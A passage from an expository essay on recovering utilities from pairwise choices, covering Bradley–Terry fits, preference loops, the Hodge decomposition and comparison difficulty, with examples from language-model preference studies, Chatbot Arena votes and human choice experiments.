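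The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were otherwise robust, correlating highly across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels. But when outcomes differ this much in value, the correlation can be high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks.

### Several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer follows one of them. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks of 50 items each. The tasks were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

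Their test looks for failures of strong stochastic transitivity. They rank the items by average share of wins, take every set of three in that order, and measure how far P(A,C) falls short of the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). To see how much of this shortfall could come from sampling noise, they fit a curve that turns differences in average share of wins into choice probabilities, and simulate 1,000 data sets from it. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall is significantly larger than in the simulations.

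They then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings. Each ordering k has a weight π_k, its own utilities and a share α_k of answers decided by coin flip, so

P(A,B) = Σ π_k·[α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(u_Ak − u_Bk)))].

They counted the orderings with a measure that gives less weight to rare ones. Human answers to the car dilemmas split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which count as 2.6 orderings. The most common one protects children and pregnant women, and the next protects doctors and executives. For the language models, the count ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the car dilemmas, similar to the most common human one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.9.

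Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when choices come from a single utility function rather than several orderings. Uneven comparison difficulty can cause this, and so can unequal variances like those in the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and their noise has standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A beats B 92% of the time, and B and C split evenly, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, but A does so only 63% of the time. Chawla and colleagues list Mazeika and colleagues' model among those their test rejects, but the test rules out only noise that is independent and equal for all items.

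Some of the choices are harder to explain by uneven difficulty. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If the noise is symmetric, uneven difficulty can't produce such a loop in the majority choices.

The design of the experiment might itself produce loops. In the published procedure, each pair of items gets two random letters as labels and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model favours certain letters, the bias shifts a pair's result in the same direction every time, so repetition doesn't remove it. Three equally good items will form a loop if the favoured letter happens to go to item 1 against item 2, item 2 against item 3, and item 3 against item 1.

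The checks for position bias have a similar gap. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within each combination of wording and order and still found violations. But within each combination, the item with the lower number in the data set is always in the same position, so fixing the order keeps the position bias constant instead of removing it. Suppose the lower-numbered item always comes first, being listed first adds 1 unit of utility, and items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Position bias alone then creates a loop, because item 1 beats item 2 by 0.2, item 2 beats item 3 by 0.2, and item 3 beats item 1 by 0.6. The main test avoids this problem by pooling the two orders, but it also pools the four wordings, which may lead to different rankings.

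The size of the violations is also only loosely related to the number of orderings, with a correlation of about 0.3 across 27 combinations of model and task. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B fits a single ordering, yet its average shortfall within fixed wordings and orders typically exceeds the simulated one by 7.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 14B fits about four orderings on the same task, and its excess is 2.1 points.

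Violations on factual questions show that a model's choices can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third of 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the dominant ordering. Of the sets of three cities that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. The same kind of confusion could affect answers to moral questions, which can't be checked against a census.

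The best evidence for mixtures is that they predict new choices. When the researchers left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and fitted the models to the rest, the mixture usually predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes. Letter effects can't explain these gains, because random labels on one pair don't help predict choices on another. But a single utility function might predict just as well if it allowed some comparisons to be harder than others, since the difficulty of comparing certain kinds of items would also carry over to new pairs.

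Independent answers to separate prompts can't show whether a model keeps to one ordering from one question to the next. A more direct test would put several questions in the same prompt. If DeepSeek-R1 14B alternates between rankings, then whenever it places Denver above one mid-sized city, it should tend to place Denver above the others too. If the inconsistency comes from separate errors on each pair, one answer should be of little use in predicting the next. This test could still mislead, because the model's earlier answers would be in the prompt and it may stay consistent with them.

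## What a loop does to the recovered utilities

A fitting method takes a record of choices and returns one number per option, whether the loops in that record come from slips, from a rule like Tversky's, or from the order in which a prompt lists the answers. A loop's effect on those numbers can be calculated, and small examples show most of it.

### The loop-sum condition

Write ℓ_AB for the log odds of choosing A over B, so that ℓ_BA = −ℓ_AB. Under Bradley–Terry, log odds add up along a chain of options, so they must cancel when the chain returns to its start:

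ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0.

The same holds for longer loops. Xing (2026) also proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the comparisons connect all the options and the log odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of utilities reproduces the log odds exactly, and it is unique apart from an added constant. If one option is given a utility of zero, the utility of each other option is the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons from the first option to it. Every chain gives the same sum because the log odds add up to zero around every loop.

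*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) points out that currencies work the same way. A single price list for dollars, euros and yen exists only if changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars returns the original sum. The logarithms of the exchange rates correspond to the log odds.

Bradley–Terry utilities can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log odds around every cycle of options add up to zero. This condition is much stricter than an absence of preference loops. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. These choices rank the options A, B, C without a loop, but the log odds from A to B to C and back to A are about 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. No utilities can reproduce all three probabilities, because the first two would require A to beat C 88% of the time.

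If the data cover every pair of options, checking every set of three is enough to tell whether the log odds add up to zero around every loop. A loop through four options splits into two triangles that share a diagonal, and the diagonal's log odds cancel because the triangles cross it in opposite directions. If some pairs are missing, checking the triangles may not be enough. For example, if the data contain only the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, there is no triangle to check, but the four log odds can still fail to add up to zero.

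### The closest match

Real data hardly ever meet the condition exactly, and Pukdee and colleagues prove what a Bradley–Terry fit returns when they don't. Let p_AB be the true probability of choosing A over B, q_AB the fitted one, and w_AB the share of all comparisons that are between A and B. With plenty of data, maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing

Σ w_AB · [p_AB·ln(p_AB/q_AB) + (1 − p_AB)·ln((1 − p_AB)/(1 − q_AB))],

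where the sum runs over all pairs. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse the fitted probability predicts a choice than the true one would, and it is zero only when the two agree. The fit is therefore the closest match that any utility function can achieve, and a pair counts for more the more often it comes up.

When all the choices are fairly close to even, there is a simpler description. Xing shows that the fitted utilities are then very nearly the ones that minimize

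Σ w_AB · (ℓ_AB − (u_A − u_B))²,

which is ordinary weighted least squares. If every pair comes up equally often, the solution is just an average. With n options and utilities that sum to zero,

u_A = (1/n) · Σ ℓ_AB,

where the sum runs over all of A's rivals. Jiang and colleagues identify this with the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores candidates by how they do against all their rivals.

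The weights can matter a great deal. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) describes three players of rock-paper-scissors, each of whom always makes the same move. If every pair plays equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the players equal utilities. This is a fair description of their overall strength, but the model then predicts an even split in every match, when the result is always certain. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, Bradley–Terry ranks rock first, and that ranking comes entirely from the schedule. With twice as many of those matches, the utilities are 0.42 for rock, 0 for paper and −0.42 for scissors, which gives rock a 60% chance against paper, which it never beats.

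The schedule can also mislead when there are no preference loops. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the better option wins 73% of the time in every pair, however far apart the two options are. An analyst with data only on A against D, B against C and C against D will set D to 0, C to 1, B to 2 and A to 1. These utilities fit the data perfectly, and there is no loop sum to check because the three pairs don't form a loop. But they put B above A, even though A would win 73% of direct comparisons with B.

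### A utility part and a cyclic component

Least squares splits the log odds into the differences between the fitted utilities and a remainder, called the cyclic component. This is the Hodge decomposition, a standard tool in geometry and physics that Jiang and colleagues applied to rankings. Here is the split for the three options above, where the preferred option in each pair wins 73% of the time and every pair comes up equally often.

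| Choice | Log odds | Utility part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |

The utilities are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The log odds add up to 1 around the loop, and the cyclic component spreads that sum evenly over the three pairs. It gives each option an advantage of 1/3 over one rival and a disadvantage of 1/3 against the other. These cancel when we average over rivals, so the cyclic component doesn't affect the utilities, and we can't recover it from them.

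Summed over all pairs, the squares of the utility part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the log odds, as in Pythagoras's theorem. In the table, the squared log odds total 3, with 8/3 from the utility part and 1/3 from the cyclic part. The cyclic share is therefore 11%, even though these choices never form a loop. When some pairs come up more often than others, the same holds for weighted squares.

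Choices can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives an example in which A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and a cyclic component of size β runs from A to B to C and back to A. The log odds are then 1 + β for A over B, 1 + β for B over C, and 2 − β for A over C. If β is zero, Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Strong stochastic transitivity holds until β reaches 1/2, and weak stochastic transitivity until β reaches 2. Above 2, C beats A and the majority choices form a loop. The least-squares gaps between the utilities are the same for every β, so a chooser who fits Bradley–Terry exactly and one whose choices loop can have identical utilities and differ only in the cyclic component.

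A negative β gives something like Luce's coffee drinker, who can't taste a small difference but notices a large one. With β = −1, A beats B half the time, B beats C half the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. The least-squares utilities still put A one unit above B and B one unit above C, which implies that A beats B 73% of the time.

For the same choices, the exact Bradley–Terry fit puts the utilities only 0.67 apart. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, stress that a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses need not recover the utility part of the decomposition, even if every pair comes up equally often. The two methods can also disagree about the best option. Suppose B beats A 73% of the time and C 88% of the time, while A beats C 99.3% of the time. Least squares puts A first because log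 odds grow without limit as a share nears 100%, and A's near-certain win over C has log odds of about 5. Bradley–Terry puts B first. When the splits are close to even, the two methods give almost the same numbers, so the averages are still a good guide to the Bradley–Terry fit.

Most of the ways choices could vary are cyclic. With n options, an analyst has n − 1 utility gaps to estimate, but the cyclic component contains a further (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers. These counts are 4 and 6 for five options, and 99 and 4,851 for a hundred. If the log odds were pure noise, equally large for every pair, the cyclic share would average 60% with five options and 98% with a hundred. A large cyclic share in a small sample may therefore mean very little until someone compares it with the share chance would produce.

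The location of the cyclic component also matters. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a crowd of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. All the loops are then within the groups, so an analyst can trust the utilities to rank truffles above hot dogs, but not to rank truffles against caviar.

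### One reversed answer among five options

Suppose there are five options and, before one pair is reversed, the better option in every pair wins with log odds of 1, or 73% of the time. The best option has four positive log odds, so its least-squares utility is 4/5 = 0.8. The second-best has three positive and one negative, which gives 2/5 = 0.4, and so on down to −0.8 for the worst.

| Option | Consistent order | Second-worst beats second-best | Worst beats best |
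|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second-best | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-worst | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Worst | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Cyclic share | 20% | 36% | 68% |

When the second-worst option beats the second-best, the middle three options form a loop and all get a utility of exactly 0. The gaps separating them from the best and worst options double from 0.4 to 0.8, although no comparison with the best or worst option has changed. The equal utilities don't establish that the middle three are close in value. The exact Bradley–Terry fit shows the same pattern, with utilities of ±0.84, ±0.41 and 0 before the reversal, and ±0.82 and three zeros after it.

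Reversing one answer always moves the new winner up by 2/5 and the new loser down by 2/5, which is one step each on the original scale. If the two options were neighbours, they swap places and there is no loop. If they were two places apart, they tie with the option between them. If they were further apart, they stay in order, but each ties with the neighbour it moved towards. In the last column, the reversal creates three loops of three options each, and the utilities form two tied pairs with the middle option alone between them.

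The same rule holds for longer lists, with steps of 2/n. If the worst of a hundred options beats the best, the reversal creates 98 loops but moves only those two utilities, by 0.02 each. Many loops can therefore leave the recovered utilities almost unchanged.

Tversky's first student shows how far loops can squash a real person's utilities. The student's majority choices among five gambles formed as many loops as possible, and the gambles' total wins were almost level, at between 1.85 and 2.15 out of a possible 4. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the gambles utilities between −0.12 and 0.12, which on their own would suggest that the student hardly cared which one they got. The fit predicts that no pair will split more unevenly than 56% to 44%, but three of the ten pairs split 85% to 15%. The cyclic share of the student's log odds is 98%.

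### Why perfect consistency leaves the gaps open

Jan, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, posted an experiment online that shows the same squashing in a small neural network. The network learned to assign a utility to each item in an ordered list, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of items. When all the answers followed the order, the loss fell almost to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities were roughly evenly spaced. When 10% of the answers were random, the network still recovered the right order. When some of the answers formed a loop, it recovered roughly the right order but squashed the utilities near the loop.

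A table with one utility per item would have worked as well, and Jan agreed in the discussion that the network was overkill for this example. The example used a network to match the way developers usually learn preferences.

Error-free answers show only the order of the items, so the even spacing in the first run is not evidence of how far apart their utilities are. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 can bring the loss as close to zero as we like if we multiply them by a large enough number, and so can utilities of 1, 2 and 300.

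The even spacing came from the training. If a table of utilities starts with every entry at zero, the first training step moves each option's utility in proportion to its wins minus its losses. For five options in a strict order, these differences are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which are evenly spaced. Later, most of the remaining loss comes from the narrowest gaps, so training widens those fastest, which also favours even spacing. A network needn't follow exactly the path a table does, but something similar probably happened here. Longer training would have produced wider gaps from the same answers.

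Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite gaps, which the first section described, is easier to use when drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from A to B if anyone has ever chosen A over B. The best-fitting utilities are finite and unique (apart from the added constant) exactly when every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) traces this condition to a 1957 paper by Lester Ford, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo with it as well. The comparisons can connect all the options and still fail this condition. If one option never loses, for example, no arrow points to it, and its fitted utility is infinite. The fitted probabilities for its comparisons are then 0 or 1, which Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood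 estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe as a drawback of the model.

Loops therefore help to make the gaps finite. Suppose five options follow a strict order through hundreds of comparisons, until the worst beats the best once. The arrows already led from the best option down to the worst, and the upset adds one from the worst back to the best. Every gap now has a finite best estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on one answer that may have been a slip.

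The condition also explains the squashing in Jan's network. Suppose three neighbouring items form a loop and every other answer follows the order without error. Within the loop, following the arrows leads from each item to the other two, so the gaps between them are finite. If the three pairs come up equally often, the gaps are zero, because each item wins once and loses once. No arrow leads from the loop to any item above it, or from any item below it to the loop, so those gaps have no limit. As training goes on, the rest of the list keeps spreading out while the three items stay together.

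If the network's 10% were instead coin flips, half of them were right by luck, and the better item won 95% of the time in every pair, however far apart the two items were. The occasional losses make all the gaps finite but don't change the order, because better items still win more comparisons. For five options, a Bradley–Terry fit to these choices gives utilities of about ±3.2, ±1.5 and 0. The spacing is again roughly even, and again it carries no information about the items, since the slip rate is the same for every pair.

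An analyst can plan the number of comparisons so that Ford's condition is likely to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition, which is that the comparisons connect all the options and that each option in every compared pair wins at least once. If Bradley–Terry is true, no option beats another with a probability above q, and each pair comes up at least L times, the chance of meeting this condition is at least

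1 − n(n − 1)·q^L.

With five options and q = 73%, 20 comparisons per pair are enough for a 95% chance. With q = 95%, the number rises to 117. These figures may be higher than necessary, because the arrows can connect all the options even if some pairs are completely one-sided. But they show that clear preferences make the size of the gaps harder to measure.

### When the ranking changes too

So far the true order has mostly survived, with some ties. Xing gives an example in which a Bradley–Terry fit gets the order wrong, although every pair comes up equally often and every majority is correct. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log odds are

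ℓ_AB = ε, ℓ_AC = ε and ℓ_BC = 5ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Each log odds is the difference in value multiplied by an attention factor, which is the inverse of what earlier sections called comparison difficulty. People can easily see that B is better than C, but they find it ten times harder to judge A against C.

If we set C's utility to zero, the least-squares solution is 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. B has the highest utility, even though A beats both B and C.

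The result also holds when ε isn't tiny. With ε = 0.4, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The exact Bradley–Terry utilities are then 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. More data won't help, since a fit approaches these utilities as the sample grows.

The reason is that Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins if every pair comes up equally often. The fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, and a higher utility always means more predicted wins. If each option is compared once with each rival, A averages 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 wins and B averages 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

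With equal numbers of comparisons, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that the fitted order agrees with the majority choice in every pair. Under this condition, if A beats B more than half the time, then A does at least as well as B against every other option. A therefore has more wins in total, so the fit must rank A above B. Xing's example satisfies the moderate form of transitivity but not the strong one, so the moderate form offers no such guarantee. Experiments often find violations of the strong form, which limits where the guarantee applies.

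The snack experiment described earlier has the same problem. If we fit Bradley–Terry to its three pooled shares with equal weights, KitKat gets 0.92, fruit snacks 0 and M&M's −0.10. Fruit snacks rank above M&M's despite losing to them, because M&M's did so badly against KitKat. A different mix of the three pairs could change the order of fruit snacks and M&M's.

### How much a utility function leaves out

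The size of the cyclic component shows how much a utility function fails to capture. Xing proves that when choices are fairly close to even, the best-fitting utilities lose

(1/8) · Σ w_AB · c_AB²

of information per comparison, where c_AB is the cyclic component for the pair. The loss is the weighted divergence that the fit minimizes, and the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The factor of 1/8 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near an even split, a small error d in the log odds costs about d²/8 in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

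For three options that beat one another in a loop, each 73% of the time, the cyclic component is 1 for every pair. The formula gives a loss of 0.125 nats, and the exact loss is 0.111. A perfect description of the choices would also improve on a coin flip by 0.111 nats per comparison, so in this case the utilities capture nothing.

Xing then looked for a cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the votes), kept the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models that these pairs connected. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Utilities for 32 models have 31 independent gaps, so the cyclic component had the other 43 of the 74 degrees of freedom.

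Sampling noise produces some cyclic component even if Bradley–Terry is exactly right. To measure this effect, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry to the votes, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number per pair as the real data, and calculated the cyclic share of each. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The real share was 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result (p = 0.007). Giving each model a single score therefore can't plausibly explain these win rates.

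The misfit is small, though. The best-fitting utilities lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 the formula predicts. After a rough correction for sampling noise, Xing estimates the real loss at about 0.0013 bits. By the same formula, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a win rate near 50%. Errors of that size leave a leaderboard usable for most purposes, although they could matter for models that are nearly tied.

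The result also depends somewhat on how Xing treated the data. It held when the minimum was 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened it to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Counting ties this way pulls every log odds towards zero, which may hide a real cyclic component. But ties are nearly a third of the votes, and a sceptic could reasonably object to leaving them out.

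The test also doesn't show that anyone's preferences loop. No individual set of three models stood out once Xing allowed for the number of sets examined, so the evidence is only that the cyclic component as a whole is larger than chance would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that choices which fail such a test are likely to be intransitive but need not be. The data pool votes from many people on many kinds of question. If some voters care most about code and others about prose, the pooled log odds can have a cyclic component even though every voter ranks the models consistently. Xing notes that the data can't separate this explanation from limited attention.

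## Why options that are hard to tell apart get nearly equal utilities

Loops can squash recovered utilities together, as the last section showed. Nearly even choices do the same without any loop, because the Bradley–Terry model turns every 55% majority into a gap of 0.2, whatever lies behind it. It is tempting to count this as a success of the method. The argument goes:

1. If people choose almost evenly between two options, they have trouble telling which is better.
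2. If people have trouble telling which of two options is better, the options are close in value.
3. So such options deserve nearly equal utilities, and a standard fit measures the gaps between utilities without any lotteries.

If this were right, an analyst could skip the thousands of lottery questions in the classical method, at least for options that people sometimes confuse.

But even choices don't always come from confusion, since a group divided into two equally large and firm camps produces them too.

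The premise that options people confuse are close in value is weaker still, because it holds only if every pair is equally hard to compare. Bradley–Terry assumes this, so it assigns nearly equal utilities to any pair that people confuse, including pairs that are, in Xing's phrase, "hard because hidden" and not "hard because close". The nearly equal utilities therefore can't serve as evidence for the premise.

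The conclusion about lotteries doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Even if every pair is equally hard to compare, the fit measures utility gaps in units of noise, and these may not match the gaps inferred from choices between lotteries, as with the choice between $10 and $11.

### Moderate utility

The earlier formula for noise that belongs to the comparison keeps value and difficulty apart. With F for an S-shaped curve and d for the comparison difficulty, it is:

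P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A,B)).

In 1976 the psychologist Henry Halff proposed the version in which d behaves like a distance. This version, called moderate utility, corresponds to the moderate form of stochastic transitivity.

Here are two pairs of options under a logistic F.

| True gap | Difficulty d | Gap divided by d | Share for the better option | Gap in a Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
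| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The true gap in the first row is ten times the gap in the second, but the fitted gap in the first row is only a tenth of the fitted gap in the second. More data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If d were the same for both pairs, the fit would divide both gaps by the same number and their ratio would be right.

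For choices that fit moderate utility, He and Natenzon show that the option people choose more than half the time always has the higher utility. They also show when one pair must be harder to compare than another. Suppose A beats B more often than it beats C, and B beats C at least half the time. The utility gap between A and C is then at least as large as the gap between A and B, so A's smaller majority over C must mean that A and C are harder to compare.

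A Bradley–Terry fit can distort the gaps between utilities. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 62% of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons, the fit puts A about 0.74 above the other two and B and C only 0.01 apart, with C wrongly above B. Yet a moderate utility model with a logistic F can produce exactly the same choice probabilities from evenly spaced utilities.

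| | u_A, u_B, u_C | d(A,B) | d(B,C) | d(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Another solution | 4, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

B lies halfway between A and C in one solution and three quarters of the way down from A to C in the other, so B and C have different utilities in both. If the shape of F is also unknown, the choices constrain the utilities even less. He and Natenzon's proof assigns the options whole-number utilities by rank, so evenly spaced utilities can fit any choices that satisfy the moderate form. Other spacings can also fit them, with suitable distances and a suitable F.

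### Two kinds of similarity

People call two options "similar" when they are close in value, but also when they share most of their features. Closeness in value makes choices between the options more even, so the recovered utilities are closer together. Shared features make the remaining difference easier to see, so choices are more one-sided and the recovered utilities are further apart.

Tversky recast the story of the pony and the two bicycles as a choice between a trip to Rome, a trip to Paris, and the same Paris trip plus a dollar.

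His model of elimination by aspects, which He and Natenzon list as a special case of moderate utility, shows why the dollar decides between the two Paris trips but not between Paris and Rome. Each option is a set of aspects with different weights, and the person picks an aspect at random, in proportion to its weight, and eliminates the options that lack it. Shared aspects eliminate nothing, so only the others matter:

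P(A over B) = (weight of A's own aspects) / (weight of A's own aspects + weight of B's own aspects).

Suppose the attractions of Paris have a total weight of 1,000, those of Rome have the same total, and an extra dollar has a weight of 1. A person then chooses Paris with the dollar over plain Paris with probability 1/1, or 100%, but chooses it over Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, or 50.02%.

Fitting Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of comparisons from these three pairs puts Paris with the dollar 0.76 above Rome and plain Paris 0.76 below it. The two Paris trips have the most in common but end up furthest apart, so the dollar appears to be worth 1.5 units. The fit predicts that adding the dollar would raise the Paris trip's share against Rome from 32% to 68%, but in fact it hardly changes the share.

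An option that is hard to compare with everything else gets a recovered utility near the middle of the scale, because that utility is roughly an average of log odds that are all near zero. Suppose someone ranks five jobs in their home city, with utilities of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and a difficulty of 1 for each pair. A sixth job, abroad, has a true utility of 3, but each comparison with a local job has a difficulty of 30. The person chooses the job abroad over each local job slightly more than half the time. A standard fit still ranks it third, because the two best local jobs are chosen so often over the other local jobs.

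### Experiments on comparison difficulty

In 1969 Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon describe three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which were equal in area. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but 67% of the time when the shapes differed more. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles.

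The true difference in area was the same in both cases, but the log odds were 1.7 for the similar shapes and 0.7 for the different ones. With equal weights, a Bradley–Terry fit puts one of the two rectangles of equal area 0.27 below the other. The lower one is the rectangle that people could easily see was smaller than the largest.

The same thing happens with gambles. Soltani and two co-authors gave 21 Caltech students a safer and a riskier gamble, adjusted for each student until the two were about equally attractive. When another gamble was plainly better than the safer one, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. When the other gamble was plainly worse than the safer one, they chose the safer one over it 96% of the time, but the riskier one over it only 67% of the time.

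He and Natenzon also find the pattern in animals. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that the frogs would choose B over C in 90% of trials.

Many of these studies describe a pair as hard only after seeing the choices. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, predict the difficulty from the options' features. They propose that a comparison is hard when it involves large trade-offs. If x_k is the level of attribute k in option x, and β_k is the value of one unit of that attribute, the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

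r = |u_x − u_y| / Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|.

The numerator is the overall difference in value. The denominator is the sum of the sizes of the differences on each attribute, so advantages and disadvantages don't cancel there. If one option is at least as good on every attribute, nothing cancels in the numerator either, and r is 1. If the advantages and disadvantages nearly balance, r is close to 0.

Their examples include three phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan B costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan C costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month, B is the cheapest at $51.20, followed by A at $52.40 and C at $64.35. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the probability of choosing the better plan is

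1 − κ − (1/2 − κ)(1 − r)^γ,

where κ is the error rate when there is no trade-off and γ controls the shape of the curve. The next table uses the values from their simulations, κ = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Comparison | Saving | Sum of separate differences | r | Share for the cheaper plan | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | $11.95 | $12.05 | 0.99 | 95% | 3.0 |
| B against C | $13.15 | $55.25 | 0.24 | 56% | 0.26 |

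B saves the customer more than A does, but a standard fit to each pair makes B's advantage over C look less than a tenth as large as A's.

The ratio also rises if someone does part of the arithmetic for the chooser. An option rated 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important attributes is 3 points better overall than one rated 3, 15 and 5, but the separate differences add up to 19, so r is 0.16. Moving 7 of the better option's points from the first attribute to the second changes its ratings to 3, 14 and 9. It is still 3 points ahead, but the separate differences now add up to only 5, so r is 0.60.

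To test the measure, Shubatt and Yang had people choose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and paid them according to the money they saved. All 662 problems had a correct answer, and the researchers repeated ten of each person's 50 questions. People contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated questions when there was almost no trade-off, and more than four times as often when the trade-off was strongest (the lowest r). This relationship did not change when the researchers controlled for the exact difference in cost, so it can't just reflect plans being close in value.

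The measure also predicted inconsistency in choices between gambles (from 16% to nearly 30%) and between payments at different dates (from about 5% to about 20%). This evidence is a little weaker because the researchers had to estimate how much people valued each option.

The ratio r is 1 whenever two options differ on only one attribute, however small the difference is. That is reasonable for prices on a page, where anyone can see that $10 is less than $11, but wrong for Luce's cups of coffee, which differ only in sugar and by too little to taste. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how obvious it is that one option is better in every respect.

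Closeness in value may even be the less important cause of noisy choices. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) paid people to identify which of two gambles had the higher average payoff, across 2,220 problems, and used their mistakes to build an index that predicts the error rate from the gambles' features. The most important feature in the index is how much the gambles' payoffs differ beyond the difference in their averages, which is close to the idea behind r.

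Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million ordinary choices between gambles. It explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as did an estimate of how close the two gambles were in value. The comparison somewhat favours the index because it includes the difference in average payoff, though they report that this difference makes up only a small part of the index.

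A standard logistic model with the same noise for every pair made the errors that moderate utility predicts. People chose the better gamble much more often than the model predicted when the comparison was easy, and much less often when it was hard. Letting the noise depend on the index improved the fit by 14%, more than adding all the extra features of prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, did.

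Difficulty in comparing options can also look like a preference. Suppose someone cares only about average payoffs and has to choose between a complicated gamble worth $10 on average and a sure $8. The difficulty lowers how often they choose the gamble towards 50%, so they seem to dislike risk. If the sure amount is $12 instead, the difficulty raises that rate towards 50%, and they seem to like risk. In both cases, the gamble's inferred utility moves towards that of the sure amount.

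Lottery questions have the same problem, because placing an option on the classical scale requires people to compare it with a series of lotteries, and those comparisons also involve trade-offs. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that people who find the comparisons hard will give answers near the middle of the list of chances on offer. This would make the utilities of poor options too high and those of good options too low. In an experiment with 302 people, answers shifted in this direction when people were asked what chance of a prize matched a sure payment, rather than what sure payment matched a given chance.

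### Differences between people

Si argues that much of the apparent evidence for comparison difficulty may come from pooling people with different tastes. The shares for KitKat, M&M's and fruit snacks described earlier fit either explanation.

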